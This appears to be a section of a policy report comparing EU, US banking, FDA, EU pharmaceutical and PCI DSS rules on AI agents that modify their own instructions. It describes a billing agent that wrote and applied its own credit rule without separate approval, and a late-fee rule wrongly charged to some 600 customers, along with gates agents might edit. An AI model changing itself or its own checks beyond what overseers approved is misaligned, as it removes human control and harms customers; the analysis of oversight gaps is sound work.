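
### Akhtyamov's legal mapping

Akhtyamov argues that his design makes self-modification fit Article 43(4), because a provider could write the permitted edits, the library and the gate's admission rule into the documentation before release. He matches other parts of the design to other duties and states what evidence he has for each. The main entries are:

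| Duty under the AI Act | What the design offers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changes determined in advance | Fixed lists of edits and replacements, and one admission rule | The code enforces the limits |
| Logging | A record written before any change takes effect | Worked in the simulation |
| Accuracy and feedback loops | Protected cases and a count of missed flags | Measured in the simulation |
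| Human oversight | Compliance staff write the rule, and some cases go to people | Design only |
| Data governance and bias | Nothing | None, as the data lack attributes such as sex or ethnic origin |

He calls the mapping a design argument, not a compliance opinion, and no examiner has reviewed it. The human-oversight entry is weaker than it looks, because the simulation's log doesn't identify a person who approved each change. Each record lists whoever put the change into use, which in the simulation is the gate's own service account.

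The argument also depends on a simulated agent that picks its edits from a list. A language model can write any sentence into an instruction file, and no provider can describe every sentence in advance. Akhtyamov says the next experiment is to test whether the limits hold with free text. Until then, the mapping best fits agents that can change only named settings or fill in a fixed format, such as ANNEAL's three kinds of patch.

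### Banks in the United States

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced guidance that banks had used to check their models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), which supersedes SR 11-7, describes validation, generally before a model's first use, and "effective challenge", which means criticism by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It also treats how often a model changes as one factor in how often to validate it.

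The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A self-modifying agent is therefore excluded as agentic AI, and a script it saves to apply a fixed rule might also be excluded as rule-based software.

The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. None of the guidance is enforceable, even for the models it covers, but the agencies can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves.

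*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. A separate request from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' computer systems.

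On 4 November, the OCC alone published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general.) The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits. The OCC (2026) recommends judging a system by what could go wrong, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

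*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a bank may document an agent's permissions before deployment and again after a material change, and may adapt its validation to how fast the system changes. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that validating an agent only once may not be enough if updates or prompts alter its behaviour. More authority or wider data access can also raise an agent's risk even if the underlying model stays the same.

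A bank would still have to decide which changes the agent makes to itself are material. The late-fee rule would not change the model or the agent's permissions. In March it would have looked like a minor courtesy to a few slow payers, so a bank that acted only on obviously material changes would have missed it.

The framework has little force by itself. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, with no mandatory steps. US supervisors had no template for controlling changes in agents when Akhtyamov wrote, and examiners now have a list of topics to raise.

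Regulators are nevertheless asking banks how they limit, approve and audit what their agents do, and how they would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank could answer all of these questions for individual payments and still have no procedure for the rules that an agent writes for itself.

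### Medical devices and medicines

US law has allowed device makers to get changes approved in advance since the end of 2022. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer make specified changes without one. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for software with AI in December 2024. It asks for three things:

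1. Description of modifications: the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. Modification protocol: it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change against set criteria, and release the update.
3. Impact assessment: it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

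Suppose a company makes software that detects irregular heartbeats from one type of sensor. Its plan might allow retraining for a second type, as long as the software still detects at least 95 per cent of irregular heartbeats and false alarms don't increase. If the retrained version detects only 93 per cent, the company can't release it under the plan. Using the software to predict heart attacks would need a new submission, because that is a different intended use.

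The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for future changes together with the device and can reject the plan. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those made by hand. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission to alter the plan, so a device can't widen its own permissions. The FDA also recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, which would rule out letting an agent save whatever lesson seems useful.

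The EU has proposed a stricter approach for medicines. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft annex on artificial intelligence, Annex 22, to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for drug factories. Under the draft, factories should not rely on models that keep learning during use for critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They should not use generative AI or large language models for these applications either. The consultation closed in October 2025, and the final text may differ.

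Static models are allowed, but the factory must put the model and the system around it under change control before use. After any change, the factory must consider whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to. It also needs measures to detect unauthorised changes. A self-modifying agent built on a language model would therefore be ruled out of critical work, both because it uses a language model and because it changes itself. It might still be allowed to suggest wording for a training manual, with a qualified person responsible for the result.

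These two approaches suit different kinds of work. A heart monitor may need to adapt to new sensors and patients, whereas a tablet factory tries to make every batch the same. The billing agent needs some of both, because customers' habits change, but how it calculates invoices should change only if the company decides to change it.

### Separate people for writing and releasing

The billing company takes card payments, so its contracts require it to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Requirement 6.5.1 covers changes to the production systems within the standard's scope. For each change, the company must record the reason and the security impact, get approval from authorised parties, test that the change doesn't weaken security, and have a way to return to a secure state.

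Requirement 6.5.4 calls for separate roles in production and in the environments where developers prepare changes, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. This is a form of segregation of duties, which the billing agent broke when it wrote a credit rule at 2:00 a.m. and applied it at 2:05.

The standard doesn't mention agents' instruction files, but a file that determines when the agent charges a card works much like program code. The script that repeated timed-out charges is program code. The safest reading is that both need approval. The approver would probably have caught a weakness in how the script handled card numbers, but might have missed the duplicate charges, because the requirement concerns security, not the accuracy of invoices.

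In a small company, one person may hold both roles if additional procedures, such as separate accounts for development and production, keep that person accountable. Separate accounts wouldn't keep an agent accountable in the same way if it loads the same instruction file in both.

### Where the rules agree and what they miss

The rules differ in who has to accept a change and when:

| Rules | Changes that need no fresh approval | Who accepts the limits |
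|---|---|---|
| AI Act, credit scoring | Those determined in advance and documented | The provider itself |
| FDA change control plans | Those in the authorised plan | The FDA |
| Draft Annex 22, critical uses | None during use | The factory, subject to inspection |
| PCI DSS | None within its scope | Authorised people at the company |
| OCC framework | The bank decides | The bank, subject to examination |

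The first four all expect the company to test and record a change, and to keep a person or organisation responsible for it. None of them lets a system widen its own limits, so a company whose agent could edit its own admission gate would have trouble complying with any of them.

Most of these rules depend on what a system is for, so they leave many agents out. Preparing invoices isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the billing company is neither a bank nor a maker of drugs or devices. Of the rules in the table, only PCI DSS would apply to its agent, and only to work that could affect card data. The duties on personal and health data also apply, but they govern how the agent uses data, not how it changes itself. If the company's shares are listed in the United States, its management must also assess its controls over financial reporting each year. Nothing else here would stop the agent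 from saving the late-fee rule.

The AI Act is also unclear about who counts as having made the change when a system modifies itself. Under Article 25, a customer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Suppose a bank buys a lending agent, and the agent writes a new decision rule based on the bank's cases. The vendor designed the learning process and the bank supplied the cases, but neither wrote the rule. The vendor and the bank would be wise to agree in their contract who must assess the rule.

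All these rules also cover the changed system more fully than the records it has altered. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that doesn't comply. That would deal with the faulty rule, but the article has no procedure for reinstating 600 late fees. Steptoe recommends that banks check whether they can find the affected customers, reconstruct what the agent did, and correct it.

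### Whether approval in advance is real oversight

Supporters of a pre-approved range of changes can argue that it lets an expert study one plan for weeks, avoiding the approval fatigue that frequent prompts can cause. It also lets the agent adapt without waiting for an engineer. In Akhtyamov's simulation, such delays usually led to more errors.

The main objection is that approving a range isn't the same as understanding everything in it. Take a range with two ways to calculate ownership, seven thresholds and five types of name match that the agent can count or ignore, roughly as in the simulation. That gives

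2 × 7 × 2⁵ = 448

possible versions of the check. In 14 of them, the agent ignores all five types of match and never flags anybody. A reviewer could approve each setting as reasonable and not notice that the range includes a check that does nothing.

When Akhtyamov removed the gate in the simulation, every harmful change the agent adopted was within the permitted range. A list of permitted changes therefore gives little protection unless an independent test decides which of them the agent may keep.

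The company could test all 448 versions and exclude those that miss too many people before anybody approved the range. That would arguably be better oversight than asking a clerk to judge each edit as it came up. If the agent can write free text, however, the company can't test every possible version. The approver then accepts the gate and its test cases without knowing which rules will pass, so the approval also covers any bad rule that the test cases fail to catch.

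The approver's independence also matters. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer whose plan it examines, but for credit scoring, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A provider in a hurry could give itself a very wide range of permitted changes, and the authorities might not look at it until something had gone wrong.
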